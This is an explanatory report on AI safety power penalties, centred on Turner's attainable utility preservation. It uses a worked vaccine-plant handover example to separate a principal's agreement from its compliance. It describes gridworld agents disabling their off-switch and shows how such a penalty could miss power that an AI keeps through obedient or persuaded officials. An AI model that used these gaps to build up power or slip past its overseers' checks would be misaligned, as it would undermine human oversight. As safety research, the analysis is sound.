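# When an AI's principals share its goals: whether their power counts as the AI's own

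## The question, the penalties and the example used throughout

A power penalty is a term that the designers of an AI system subtract from its score when an action changes how much the system could do. The idea comes from AI safety, which studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Money, computing capacity, equipment and cooperative people help with almost any goal. An AI with a badly chosen goal therefore has a reason to gather them, and in the worst case it gathers so much that people lose control over what happens next. Designers who cannot write down a flawless goal might still be able to keep the AI from becoming much more powerful as it does its task. Alexander Turner developed the best-known penalty of this type as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In 2021, on the AI safety research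 podcast AXRP, he noted that the French *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

An AI usually acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or body such as a user, a company or a government department. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to reduce deaths from an infectious disease. The AI finds the money, designs a vaccine plant and gets it built. Then it gives the ministry the keys, the staff contracts and the control software, and keeps no access itself. The ministry makes vaccines, as the AI hoped it would.

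The AI couldn't use the plant for any other purpose, so in that sense it has gained no power. But its goal is fewer deaths, and the plant now serves that goal, with hardly any difference in the number of deaths whoever runs it. An AI in this position might have as much reason to build up its principals as to build up itself, and a penalty that ignores the ministry's plant would miss that. A penalty that counts the plant, however, would punish the AI for doing its job and then handing over the results.

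### Attainable utility and the penalty built on it

The central quantity is *attainable utility*, the most of a given goal the AI can expect to achieve from a situation, taking other people's behaviour into account. Their behaviour matters later in the report because it can help or hinder the AI. A locked door is no obstacle if a colleague will open it on request, and a full warehouse is of little use if the guard won't let the AI in.

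Turner's method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give it in this form:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s$ is the AI's situation and $a$ is the action it is considering. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task, a number the designers assign to that action in that situation. Everything after the minus sign is the penalty.

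Each $R_i$ is an *auxiliary goal*, which the AI does not have and the designers use only to measure how much it could do. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for that goal if the AI takes action $a$ and then pursues $R_i$ as well as it can. $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is the attainable utility for the same goal if the AI does nothing for a step instead. The numerator adds up how much the action raises or lowers the AI's attainable utility for each auxiliary goal. The denominator adds up the attainable utilities from doing nothing, which turns the total change into a proportion. An action that doubled every auxiliary attainable utility would incur a penalty of exactly $\lambda$.

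The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified $R$. In their experiments, reaching the target earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which removed every auxiliary ability and so incurred a penalty of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was too high, above 1, the AI never reached the target.

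The vertical bars make the penalty apply equally to gains and losses in ability. Penalizing gains matters when an AI could prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the AI's operators will switch it off unless it interferes. Interfering leaves it far more able to pursue every auxiliary goal than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But when Turner first published the method, in a 2018 post under the name TurnTrout, one reader replied that penalizing gains could push an AI towards worse solutions than safety requires. The complaint applies directly to building a vaccine plant, which is a large gain. This report uses *auxiliary-goal penalty* for any penalty on changes in the AI's attainable utility on auxiliary goals.

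These penalties need a *baseline*, the situation with which the designers compare the AI's action, usually the one that would follow if it did nothing. Turner and colleagues considered using the world as it was at the start, but then the AI would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. They also considered the world as it would be if the AI had never acted. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might save it, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away so that things end up as they would have anyway. They chose to compare, at each step, acting now with doing nothing now. Each comparison then starts from the current world, including whatever people have done in response to the AI's earlier actions.

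Even this baseline has a known flaw. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described to Turner a case where an AI opens a door on its way out and the wind is about to blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but it would also change the AI's abilities compared with doing nothing, so the penalty discourages it. Turner answered that the method does not distinguish people's reactions to the AI's actions from wind coming through a door, and that he did not yet know a clean way to separate them.

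Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an AI moves from square to square. The rooms included a crate that the AI could wedge irreversibly into a corner, a person pacing back and forth, an off-switch, and a vase on a conveyor belt. The auxiliary goals were random and held no information about crates or people, yet the AI mostly reached its target without doing the damage, and as few as five goals were enough. The simplest version of the penalty failed with the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch with waiting a single step, after which the AI could still disable the switch, so the measured difference was tiny. Comparing longer stretches of inaction corrects for this. None of these rooms contained anyone who could take over something the AI had built and run it, so the results are little evidence of how the penalty would treat a handover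 to a ministry.

On AXRP, Turner gave two reasons for measuring the AI's abilities even though the worry is about people losing theirs. The first was practical: designers know what actions a robot can take, but he did not know how to write down the full range of things a person can do. The second was that if people can still correct the AI, and the AI can still do the right thing once corrected, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them. The AI's abilities thus stand in for its principals' abilities, but they are a good stand-in only as long as the principals can steer the AI. After a handover they no longer are, because the ministry can now do a great deal that the AI cannot.

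### The conjecture behind the penalty

Turner's case for penalizing power rests on a conjecture from his early 2020 post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an AI an incentive to gain power. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if an AI that pursued it perfectly would not be doing what people want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would. Turner argues first that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still make it go reasonably well, since with energy, time and competence they can build most of what they value. Second, he argues that, realistically, an AI takes that control away from them only because control helps with its own goal. If both claims hold, designers can remove most of the danger by removing the incentive to gain power,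 without having to spell out human values. Turner allows for exceptions, such as a goal best served by doing nothing, which is unaligned but harmless, and an AI that valued hurting people for its own sake, which would be dangerous even if it didn't seek power.

The conjecture came after the method. In 2018 Turner argued that an AI with an incomplete goal will fit the whole world to that goal and leave little room for any other, and the 2019 paper describes designers who specify rewards badly and need to be able to correct them later. He then added a note to the post by TurnTrout that recast the idea as a penalty on seeking power. In the note, he considers what would happen if an AI were penalized for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This variant, the *own-goal penalty*, measures the AI's attainable utility on its own goal instead of the auxiliary ones.

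Turner never stated the conjecture formally. The closest formal support comes from his theorems on optimal behaviour, which show that in certain environments the best course for most goals is to keep many options open. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to theorems of this type, including Turner's. Turner himself had grown more doubtful by 2021. He told AXRP that he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop a very capable AI from taking power while it still maximizes a goal. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he starts by admitting that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent AI with human interests, and asks whether designers can limit an AI's impact and power-seeking without a full solution. His evidence there for AUP comes from toy gridworlds and from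 more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.

The conjecture concerns power that people lose. Under Turner's post, a reader suggested that people would lose control even if a friendly AI took over. Turner replied that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it, so it is not a catastrophe by his definition. This matters for the vaccine plant because the ministry there gains power, and the conjecture does not settle how to count that power when it also serves the AI's own goal.

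### The handover in numbers

The numbers below are invented to make differences between penalties easy to see.

Without the plant, the AI can achieve 10 units of any goal, whether its own goal of preventing deaths or an auxiliary goal such as repairing roads. Each goal has its own unit, scaled to make this number 10. If the AI keeps the plant, it can achieve 100 units of any goal, because it can make vaccines, sell them, borrow against the building or put the staff on other work. The example ignores the fact that a real vaccine plant would help with some goals far more than with others. It also treats building the plant and giving it away as a single decision, with never building it as the baseline.

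The ministry case is an example of a *handover*, in which the AI builds capacity and gives it to its principals to run. What the AI can expect afterwards depends on two properties of the principals.

*Agreement*, written $c$, is the share of the handed-over capacity that principals use, unasked, in ways that serve the AI's goal. It runs from 0 to 1. For example, a mother might pay for her daughter's medical training because she wants the town to have a doctor. The daughter practises in the town because she likes the work, without being asked. For the mother's goal, $c$ is close to 1, even though the daughter would refuse if her mother asked her to give up medicine and run a restaurant.

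*Compliance*, written $o$, is the share of the handed-over capacity that principals would redirect to any goal if the AI asked. It also runs from 0 to 1. For example, a taxi driver doesn't care whether his passenger gets to the airport or the museum, and he would go to neither on his own, but he will drive to whichever one the passenger names.

With these two shares, the AI's prospects after a handover are:

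$$\text{own goal: } 10 + 90 \times \max(c, o) \qquad\qquad \text{auxiliary goal: } 10 + 90 \times o$$

The first formula uses the larger of the two shares because the AI can either leave the principals to their own plans or ask them for something, and it will do whichever serves its goal better. Using the larger share instead of the sum amounts to assuming that the two overlap as much as possible. A request to make vaccines gains nothing in any part of the plant that is already making them unasked. If the obedient part of the ministry were separate from the like-minded part, the AI could do better than the formula allows. The second formula has no $c$ because the ministry has no reason of its own to repair roads with a vaccine plant, so only a request helps with an auxiliary goal.

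The two formulas give two senses of power. *Effective power* is how far the AI's actual goal can be expected to be achieved, counting everyone whose actions serve it. After a handover, it equals $10 + 90 \times \max(c, o)$. *Retained power* is what the AI could bring about for any goal, by acting itself or by making requests that others would obey. It equals $10 + 90 \times o$. Retained power is related to Turner's formal measure, POWER, which averages attainable utility over many possible goals.

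| Situation | $c$ | $o$ | Effective power | Retained power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never builds the plant | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| The AI keeps the plant | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Handover: the ministry neither shares the goal nor obeys | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and ignores requests | 0.9 | 0 | 91 | 10 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and grants some requests | 0.9 | 0.2 | 91 | 28 |
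| Handover: the ministry cares little about the goal but obeys | 0.2 | 0.9 | 91 | 91 |

Effective power is 91 in each of the last three rows, but the AI's position is very different in each. In the last row, the AI has formally given away the plant but still commands most of it. In the fourth row, it commands only what it had at the start, and 81 of its 91 units depend on the ministry continuing to want what it wants now. A new minister with other priorities could remove those 81 units without any ill will towards the AI. The two kinds of power differ only when $c$ is larger than $o$, by $90 \times (c - o)$.

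Telling $c$ from $o$ in practice is harder than the table suggests. A ministry that grants the AI's request for more vaccines may be obeying it, or may have been about to make more anyway. A request that the ministry has no reason of its own to like is a better test. $c$ also depends on the AI's goal. If that goal were to maximize doses sold and not deaths prevented, the same ministry with the same plant would have a lower $c$ but the same $o$. An AI without formal authority can still have a high $o$ if it is good at persuading officials. Turner said on AXRP that he did not think AUP does much against manipulation, except where the AI would use manipulation to gain power.

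## First step: deciding what kind of sharing is present

The agreement and compliance figures describe what the ministry will do with the plant, but not why. The reason determines whether the figures will still hold next year, or for the next thing the AI hands over. People who say that a principal "shares the AI's goals" may mean any of three situations.

### What "sharing" can mean

The ministry may have the same *final goal* as the AI. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses that term for the ends an agent values for their own sakes. In that case, both the AI and the ministry want fewer deaths, and vaccines matter to them only as a means. The test is what the ministry would do if the best means changed. If a trial found that mosquito nets would now save more lives than vaccines, a ministry with the same final goal would sell the plant and buy nets, and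 the AI would want it to.

The ministry may instead have a different final goal that happens to call for the same use of the plant. Perhaps the minister wants to win the next election, and voters like a full vaccination programme. The question then is whether the vaccines would continue once they stopped serving the ministry's own purpose. Overlap like this is common, because some means serve many ends. Tarsney writes about *convergent instrumental goals*, such as money or staying alive, which are useful for a very wide range of final goals. A vaccine plant is less versatile than money, but an ambitious minister, a drug company and a charity might all want one. Wanting the plant isn't enough for this kind of sharing, though, since a general who wanted the building as a barracks would also welcome the handover, and his agreement with the AI would be 0.

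The ministry may instead have no preference about what the plant makes and follow whatever the AI suggests. The test is whether it would switch from vaccines to paint if the AI asked.

| What happens | Same final goal | Different final goal, same use | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets turn out to save more lives | Sells the plant, buys nets | Keeps making vaccines | Does as the AI asks |
| Voters lose interest in vaccines | Keeps making vaccines | Stops | Does as the AI asks |
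| The AI asks for paint | Refuses | Refuses | Makes paint |

Real officials will be some mixture of these, and they are easy to confuse because on an ordinary day all of them make vaccines. Someone who mistakes a shared use for a shared final goal will overestimate how long the agreement will last. Say $c$ is 0.9 while vaccines win votes and 0.3 once they don't, with a one-in-three chance of voters losing interest. The average is 0.7, so the AI's effective power is 73, not the 91 calculated from the current value of $c$. They will also expect the agreement to carry over to other assets. If the AI next hands over a database of disease outbreaks, a minister who cares about votes may publish only the flattering parts. The reverse mistake, treating a shared final goal as a temporary overlap of interests, makes the AI's gain from building up the ministry look smaller and more fragile than it is.

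Mistakes about obedience matter more for safety. An evaluator may see that the AI has given the plant away and that the ministry runs it sensibly, and conclude that $o = 0$. If $o$ is actually 0.9, the evaluator has missed 81 units of retained power. An evaluator who mistakes a like-minded ministry for an obedient one makes the opposite error and attributes to the AI 81 units of power that it can use only for its present goal.

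The table leaves out where the agreement came from. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, that changing people's preferences until they match your interests is a way of exercising power. Suppose the AI spent the year before the handover persuading officials to care about vaccines. They would now refuse to make paint, and the ministry would look like a principal that shares the goal. But an AI that could talk them into vaccines might, given another year, talk them into paint. If so, its real $o$ is higher than the refusal suggests, and evaluators would have to look at the history of the agreement to know this.

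### Friends, servants and luck

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes counted allies as part of a person's power in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), which the online course text *Hobbes on Power* reprints. He defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. This includes riches, reputation, eloquence and good luck, as well as servants and friends, "for they are strengths united". The greatest human power combines the powers of many people. In a commonwealth, one person can use everyone's powers as he wills, while in a faction their use depends on the will of each member. Hobbes calls both of them power, although the commonwealth is a case of compliance and the faction is closer to agreement.

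This is persuasive if the question is only whether help will come. A man under attack cares how many people will stand beside him, and not much about their motives. But a friend is a little different from a like-minded ally. The article *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes an earlier work in which Hobbes lists riches and friendship as further powers that people acquire through their own faculties, and explains that a person acts through them. A friend helps because you are the one who needs it, and will probably help in your next quarrel too. A member of your faction helps because he wants what you want, so he doesn't help when the quarrel is about something else. A ministry of friends would therefore obey the AI to some extent, but one that only shared its goals might not obey it at all.

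Later writers often narrowed the idea. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his will "despite resistance" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Power*). Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, objects that other people assist as well as resist. He defines an agent's social power as a capacity to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. On this definition, someone who can get a piano upstairs with the help of three willing neighbours has the power to get it upstairs. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that if both groups are optional, every power an agent has becomes social power. He would replace resistance in the definition with the people whom the outcome affects. He keeps assistance, so he and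 Abizadeh agree that an agent's power can include what it does with others' help, which is the point that matters for the vaccine plant.

Abizadeh's definition also ties power to particular outcomes. With the ministry's help, the AI can prevent deaths but can't repair roads. Specifying the outcome resolves much of the argument over whether the handover leaves the AI "powerful". Effective power is the AI's power to achieve its own goal, while retained power is its power to achieve goals in general.

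After the handover, the AI has nothing left to do. The political theorist Brian Barry thought it a mistake to call people powerful just because things go their way without their doing anything. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes the definitions from his essay "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying, *decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try, and *success* is the sum of the two, the probability of getting what you want if you try. Barry measures power by how much opposition you can overcome, so an actor is more powerful if he remains decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences in other people.

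Lukes and Haglund illustrate this with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests are usually closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico gets what it wants more often, but on Barry's view it is luckier and no more powerful. The best argument for this view is that if American policy changed, Mexico's successes would disappear even though it had lost no money, soldiers or skill, and it would be odd to say that it had lost its power.

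Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, objects that some people are so powerful that they get what they want without trying. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he has said a word. Success without trying therefore can't be enough to show that someone is merely lucky. This is a good objection to treating "without trying" as the test, but it doesn't help much with like-minded allies, because the henchmen are obedient and would do whatever the godfather came to want. The case is still useful for estimating $o$. If officials read an AI's forecasts, guess what it would prefer and act accordingly, there will be no record of requests, and an evaluator who only counts requests would score them at 0.

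### A vote among three

Success and decisiveness can differ greatly, as in a committee where Ana, Ben and Carla decide proposals by majority. Carla votes by tossing a coin, Ana has a preference on each proposal, and Ben may be any one of three people.

If Ben makes up his own mind, he is as likely to vote against Ana as with her. Ana then fails only when Ben and Carla both oppose her, which happens 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time, so she succeeds 3/4 of the time. Her vote decides the outcome when Ben and Carla disagree, which is half the time.

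If Ben shares Ana's preferences, their two votes always win, so she gets what she wants every time. But if she voted against her own wish, Ben would still vote for it, and the result would depend on Carla's coin. Ana's vote therefore makes a difference only half the time, as it did before.

If Ben obeys Ana and copies her vote, she again succeeds every time. But now her vote always decides the outcome, because if she voted against her own wish, Ben would copy her and they would defeat the proposal she wanted.

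We find Ana's luck in Barry's sense by replacing her vote with a coin flip. For the last column of the table, we choose a new goal for Ana at random and have her vote for it, while Ben's goal stays the same. Designers do something similar when they score an AI on auxiliary goals.

| Ben | Success | Luck | Vote is decisive | Success on a randomly drawn wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up his own mind | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
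| Shares Ana's preferences | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Obeys Ana | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

A like-minded Ben raises Ana's luck from 1/2 to 3/4 and her success from 3/4 to 1, and he does nothing for her decisiveness. An obedient Ben gives her the same success by making her decisive. (In Barry's terms, what Ana gains by trying is success minus luck. That is half of the decisiveness column, because a coin casts the vote she wants half of the time anyway.)

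Ana's chance of getting her actual wish corresponds to effective power, and her chance of getting a randomly drawn wish corresponds to retained power. When Ben is like-minded, half of the random wishes suit him, and Ana is certain to get those. She gets the other half only if Carla's coin lands in her favor, so her average chance is 3/4, the same as with an independent Ben. Similarly, a ministry that shares the AI's goal but ignores its requests adds only to the AI's effective power.

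A formula from voting theory connects the two columns. Under the *Penrose-Banzhaf measure*, in which every other voter decides independently and is equally likely to go either way, success equals 1/2 plus half of decisiveness. With an independent Ben, that is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Success then adds no information to decisiveness, but *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) notes that the relation holds only for that measure. With a like-minded Ben, the formula would give 3/4, but Ana's success is actually 1. So counting how often things turn out as an AI would like can't show how much it controls, unless the people around it decide independently of its goals.

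Decisiveness also has a weakness. In a unanimous vote of three, no voter is decisive, since the other two would have carried the proposal anyway, but it would be strange to say that none of them helped. Abizadeh makes the same point with three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. Any two of them are strong enough, so none is necessary or sufficient, but each belongs to two of the three pairs that would have done it. The measure in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) gives a voter credit of 2/3 in the unanimous case for this *partial efficacy*. If Ana gets a credit of 1 whenever she is decisive, 2/3 when all three agree and 0 when she loses, she averages 2/3 with an independent Ben, 5/6 with a like-minded one and 1 with an obedient one.

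On this way of counting, a like-minded ally does add something. Abizadeh makes a related argument in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), that accounts of power that ignore the power of numbers cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face. Suppose four members of a five-person committee always agree and the fifth always disagrees. Every vote is four to one, so no single vote is ever decisive, and by that standard the four are as powerless as the one who always loses. That seems plainly wrong about the group of four. But partial efficacy measures whether Ana helped to produce the result, and it's a good basis for giving credit or blame. In the handover, the AI clearly helped, since it built the plant. A designer worried about a badly chosen goal wants to know whether the AI could have obtained a different result, and decisiveness is a better guide to that.

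### When the luck lasts

Agreement can be fragile, but it often lasts for decades. In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), the political scientist Keith Dowding calls some groups *systematically lucky* because their place in society gets them what they want without their having to act. His example is capitalists in a country where parties compete for votes. Politicians facing an election have their own reasons not to damage the economy, so business gets much of what it wants without asking.

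Dowding separates luck from power by imagining that everything stays the same except what other people want. An actor's power is the probability of getting what he wants, if he acts, across all of those possible worlds. Unlike luck and decisiveness, it does not vary with other people's preferences. A practical test is to wait until someone challenges the actor's interests. If capitalists are powerful, they will respond, and if they are only lucky, they will be unable to. Likewise, if a new minister switches the plant to making paint and the AI can do nothing about it, the AI was lucky.

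Dowding's procedure resembles Turner's POWER, but Turner varies the agent's goals while holding other people fixed, whereas Dowding varies the other people while holding the agent's goal fixed. This makes no difference for a like-minded Ben, who ends up agreeing with Ana half of the time either way, but it can for an obedient Ben. If he copies Ana out of affection, his affection is one of the preferences that Dowding varies, so Ana keeps his vote only if she has money or some other hold over him. Dowding accordingly traces social power to the resources that people bring to a bargain. An AI with an obedient ministry and nothing to bargain with would be powerful by Turner's method but merely lucky by Dowding's. Turner's answer is the useful one for safety, because an AI with bad intentions could use that obedience today, even if it might soon lose it.

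Lukes and Haglund reject the idea of systematic luck. They say luck means either chance or fate, and neither explains why the same people keep winning. Capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, since governments know a fall in investment would hurt them. A country's institutions, which come from past political choices, also affect how much power its capitalists have, as a comparison with Scandinavia shows. In their view, Dowding sees only luck because he looks at a single moment and leaves out this history.

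Their complaint about history applies fairly well to the vaccine plant. After the handover, with $c = 0.9$ and $o = 0$, the AI gets 81 of its 91 units without further effort, so in Barry's terms they are luck. But the AI chose to build the plant and chose whom to give it to, probably because it could predict what this ministry would do. When it made that choice, it was decisive over all 81 units. Whether they count as power or luck therefore depends on whether we look at the AI before or after the handover. A penalty scores an action when the AI is deciding whether to take it, so calling the later benefits "luck" is no reason to leave them out of the score.

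Abizadeh goes further and argues that some people have power simply because others in the same position want the same things. He imagines a small business owner who can't move away, in a place where hundreds of other owners can. The government keeps taxes low so that the others won't leave. The immobile owner causes none of this, and nobody would care if he threatened to go. Abizadeh still says that he has power, because outcomes would keep following his preferences. If owners came to need educated workers more than low taxes, he and the others would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. By contrast, someone who drinks from a reliable public water system merely benefits from it, because the pipes would still deliver water if she came to prefer kombucha.

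Abizadeh's test separates two kinds of ministry that Barry and Dowding would group together as luck. When the trial comes out in favour of nets, a ministry with the same final goal moves with the AI, like the other business owners. A ministry that makes vaccines to win votes carries on as before, like the water pipes. So the test gives some reason to count a shared final goal as more than a convenience, and evaluators should expect it to be worth more to the AI. Dowding might answer that the business owners are powerful as a group while the immobile owner is lucky as an individual. He later titled a reply to his commentators *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*. Abizadeh suspects that someone whose power comes only from sharing preferences with others isn't a proper target of blame, though others might reasonably demand preventive measures of that person.

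The trouble with applying this test to an AI is that the result depends on what makes the AI's preferences change. A servant who has learned to want only what his master wants will always get what he wants, even when his master's wishes change. Outcomes follow his preferences perfectly, but hardly anyone would call him powerful. An AI that people have trained to adopt the ministry's goals is in a similar position. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* handles the servant better. Under its definition, agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The servant can't do that, because his master would ignore him if he alone came to want something else. To check an AI in the same way, evaluators would have to change its goal and leave the ministry's alone. A request for paint would do this, but a new trial about nets would not,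 since it changes what both of them want at once.

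## Second step: scoring the handover on auxiliary goals

Designers who use the auxiliary-goal penalty run this kind of check on paper. They replace the AI's goal with another, keep the ministry's goal the same, and calculate how much the AI could then achieve.

### The scores

Suppose the weight is 1 and there are two auxiliary goals, repairing roads and printing schoolbooks. If the AI keeps the plant, its attainable utility on each goal rises from 10 to 100, a total change of 180. Dividing this by the total from doing nothing, which is 20, gives a penalty of 9. More auxiliary goals of the same kind would leave the penalty at 9, since both totals would grow in proportion.

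After a handover, the AI can achieve 10 + 90 × $o$ units of an auxiliary goal. The change from doing nothing is 90 × $o$, and dividing by 10 gives a penalty of 9 × $o$.

| Situation | $c$ | $o$ | Attainable utility on an auxiliary goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the plant | – | – | 100 | 9 |
| Handover: the ministry neither shares the goal nor obeys | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and ignores requests | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
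| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and grants some requests | 0.9 | 0.2 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Handover: the ministry cares little about the goal but obeys | 0.2 | 0.9 | 91 | 8.1 |

The second and third rows have the same score, although the third is 81 units better for the AI's own goal. Their scores also don't depend on the size of the plant. If the plant were ten times as large, keeping it would add 900 units and score 90, but giving it to a ministry that ignores requests would still score 0.

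The scores affect what the AI chooses. Suppose the designers assign a reward of 5 for a working plant, whoever runs it. Keeping the plant is then worth 5 − 9 = −4, so the AI would do better to build nothing. Giving it to the obedient ministry is worth 5 − 8.1 = −3.1, and giving it to the like-minded ministry that ignores requests is worth the full 5. The penalty therefore gives the AI a reason to hand over the plant and to choose a recipient that won't take its orders, and designers would probably welcome both effects.

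Choosing a different weight can't change the third row, because any weight times 0 is 0. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the usual way of choosing the weight, which is to start high and lower it until the AI does what the designers want. They warn that the useful range can be narrow, so one step down may take the AI from doing nothing to doing harm. In the plant example, an AI whose only choice was between keeping the plant and building nothing would start to build once the weight fell below 5/9, or about 0.56. An AI that could also hand the plant to a like-minded, independent ministry would build it at any weight. At a weight of 1,000, it would refuse to keep a spare key that gave it the use of 1% of the plant, because the penalty would be 90, but it would still build the whole plant for the ministry.

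### Why agreement drops out

The designers change the AI's goal only hypothetically, so the ministry still wants fewer deaths and keeps making vaccines. If the AI's new goal is to build roads, the two no longer agree, and the ministry's willingness to make vaccines doesn't help the AI. An obedient ministry would still help, because it would follow the new requests as readily as the old ones. Ana's random wishes worked in the same way in the committee example.

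Turner and colleagues use a single function that gives the probability of each next situation, given the current one and the AI's action. This function covers the behavior of people as well as objects such as clocks and conveyor belts. It can represent the fact that a minister would refuse a request for road money, but it does not represent the reason separately.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explained the general consequence in his 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. If an agent fully controls a helper, the penalty counts what the helper can do, because giving it orders is one of the agent's own options. The penalty need not count a helper that acts for the agent without being under its control. Armstrong's point about machines also applies to a ministry. One reader observed that the penalty can't distinguish people from helper machines, and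 compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends partly on the son's age. Turner replied that responsibility is irrelevant to measuring impact. He is right about the calculation, since $o$ is the same number whoever the helper is.

The zero penalty also depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Suppose the designers use ten, and one of them is keeping hospital beds free. The ministry's vaccinations serve that goal without anyone asking, so if the ministry's agreement with it is 0.9, the AI's attainable utility on it rises from 10 to 91. The other nine don't change, so the penalty is 81/100 = 0.81, even though the ministry ignores every request. Agreement affects the penalty whenever an auxiliary goal resembles what the ministry already does. The extreme case is scoring the AI on its own goal, as the own-goal penalty does.

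### When the AI can persuade or pay

An AI that wanted to repair roads would use whatever influence it had over the ministry, and its attainable utility includes the results.

If the AI has an even chance of persuading the ministry to lend 40% of the plant's capacity to road repair, it can expect to redirect 20%, so $o$ is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.8. A more persuasive AI would score higher with the same plant and ministry. Now suppose the ministry takes no advice but rents out idle capacity, and the AI could spend 6 of its 10 units to get capacity worth 30. It would have 4 + 30 = 34 units for road repair, and the penalty would be 2.4. The score rises even if the ministry is happy with the deal, because the plant lets the AI do more with its money, whatever its goal.

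These scores are only as accurate as the estimate of how the ministry would respond to requests nobody has made. In the 2019 experiments, the AI learned its attainable utilities by trial and error over thousands of attempts, starting with random moves. No ministry would tolerate thousands of random requests for paint, so a real AI would have to predict the answers from a model of the officials. If the model underestimates the AI's persuasiveness, a handover that should score 3 may score 0.

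### Building first and giving away later

The scores in the table cover building and giving away as one decision. Scoring them separately gives a surprising result under Turner and colleagues' baseline, which compares each step with doing nothing at that step.

When the AI finishes the plant, it still has the option of keeping it, so its attainable utility on each auxiliary goal rises from 10 to 100 and the step scores 9. At the next step, giving the plant to a ministry that ignores requests would leave the AI with 10, while doing nothing would leave it with 100. The penalty applies to losses as well as gains, so the handover scores 90/100 = 0.9, bringing the total to 9.9. An AI that kept the plant would score only the 9 for building it. Over these two steps, the penalty therefore slightly favours keeping the plant, and the added penalty for giving it away is largest when the ministry is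 most independent.

If the designers compare the AI's situation with one in which it never acted, the AI gets a penalty of 9 for every step that it holds the plant and 0 once it has let go, so it has a good reason to let go quickly. But the same baseline leads a robot to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a consequence of the task, like the vase's survival, from undoing something that was only a means to it, like opening a door on the way to the shop. They conclude that the baselines in use either remove the incentive for both kinds of undoing or allow both, and that avoiding side effects needs a new baseline. Handing over the plant resembles closing the door, because it undoes the AI's control and leaves the vaccines.

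Designers could avoid the problem with a contract. If the ministry owns the site and the materials from the first day, and the AI can't divert them, then the AI never has 100 units to lose. Each step scores 0, as in the single decision.

### What the experiments tested

The published experiments came before much of this discussion, and none contains a handover. The 2019 gridworld study used five rooms and gave the AI at most 20 moves in each. The AI earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers secretly subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused the side effect the room was built to detect. The default settings were 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. The AI trained for 6,000 attempts, the first 4,000 with random moves, and the researchers averaged the learning curves over 50 runs.

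With no penalty, the AI failed three of the five rooms. It wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. The complete method passed all five. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. A version that penalized only losses of ability disabled the off-switch. A version that used the starting situation as its point of comparison also disabled the off-switch, and it stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. A version that instead used what would have happened if the AI had never acted failed with the vase, as expected.

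The people in these rooms are objects that move or wait. One paces and vanishes if the AI touches him, and another stands where the pallet will arrive. Neither can pick up a tool, refuse a request or want anything, so $c$ and $o$ have no meaning in these rooms.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. It has billions of possible situations, compared with dozens in the small rooms. The AI walks around a large grid and sees 25 by 25 squares at a time. Its task is to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones, while fragile patterns of green cells grow nearby. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end with where they would have been if the game had run undisturbed.

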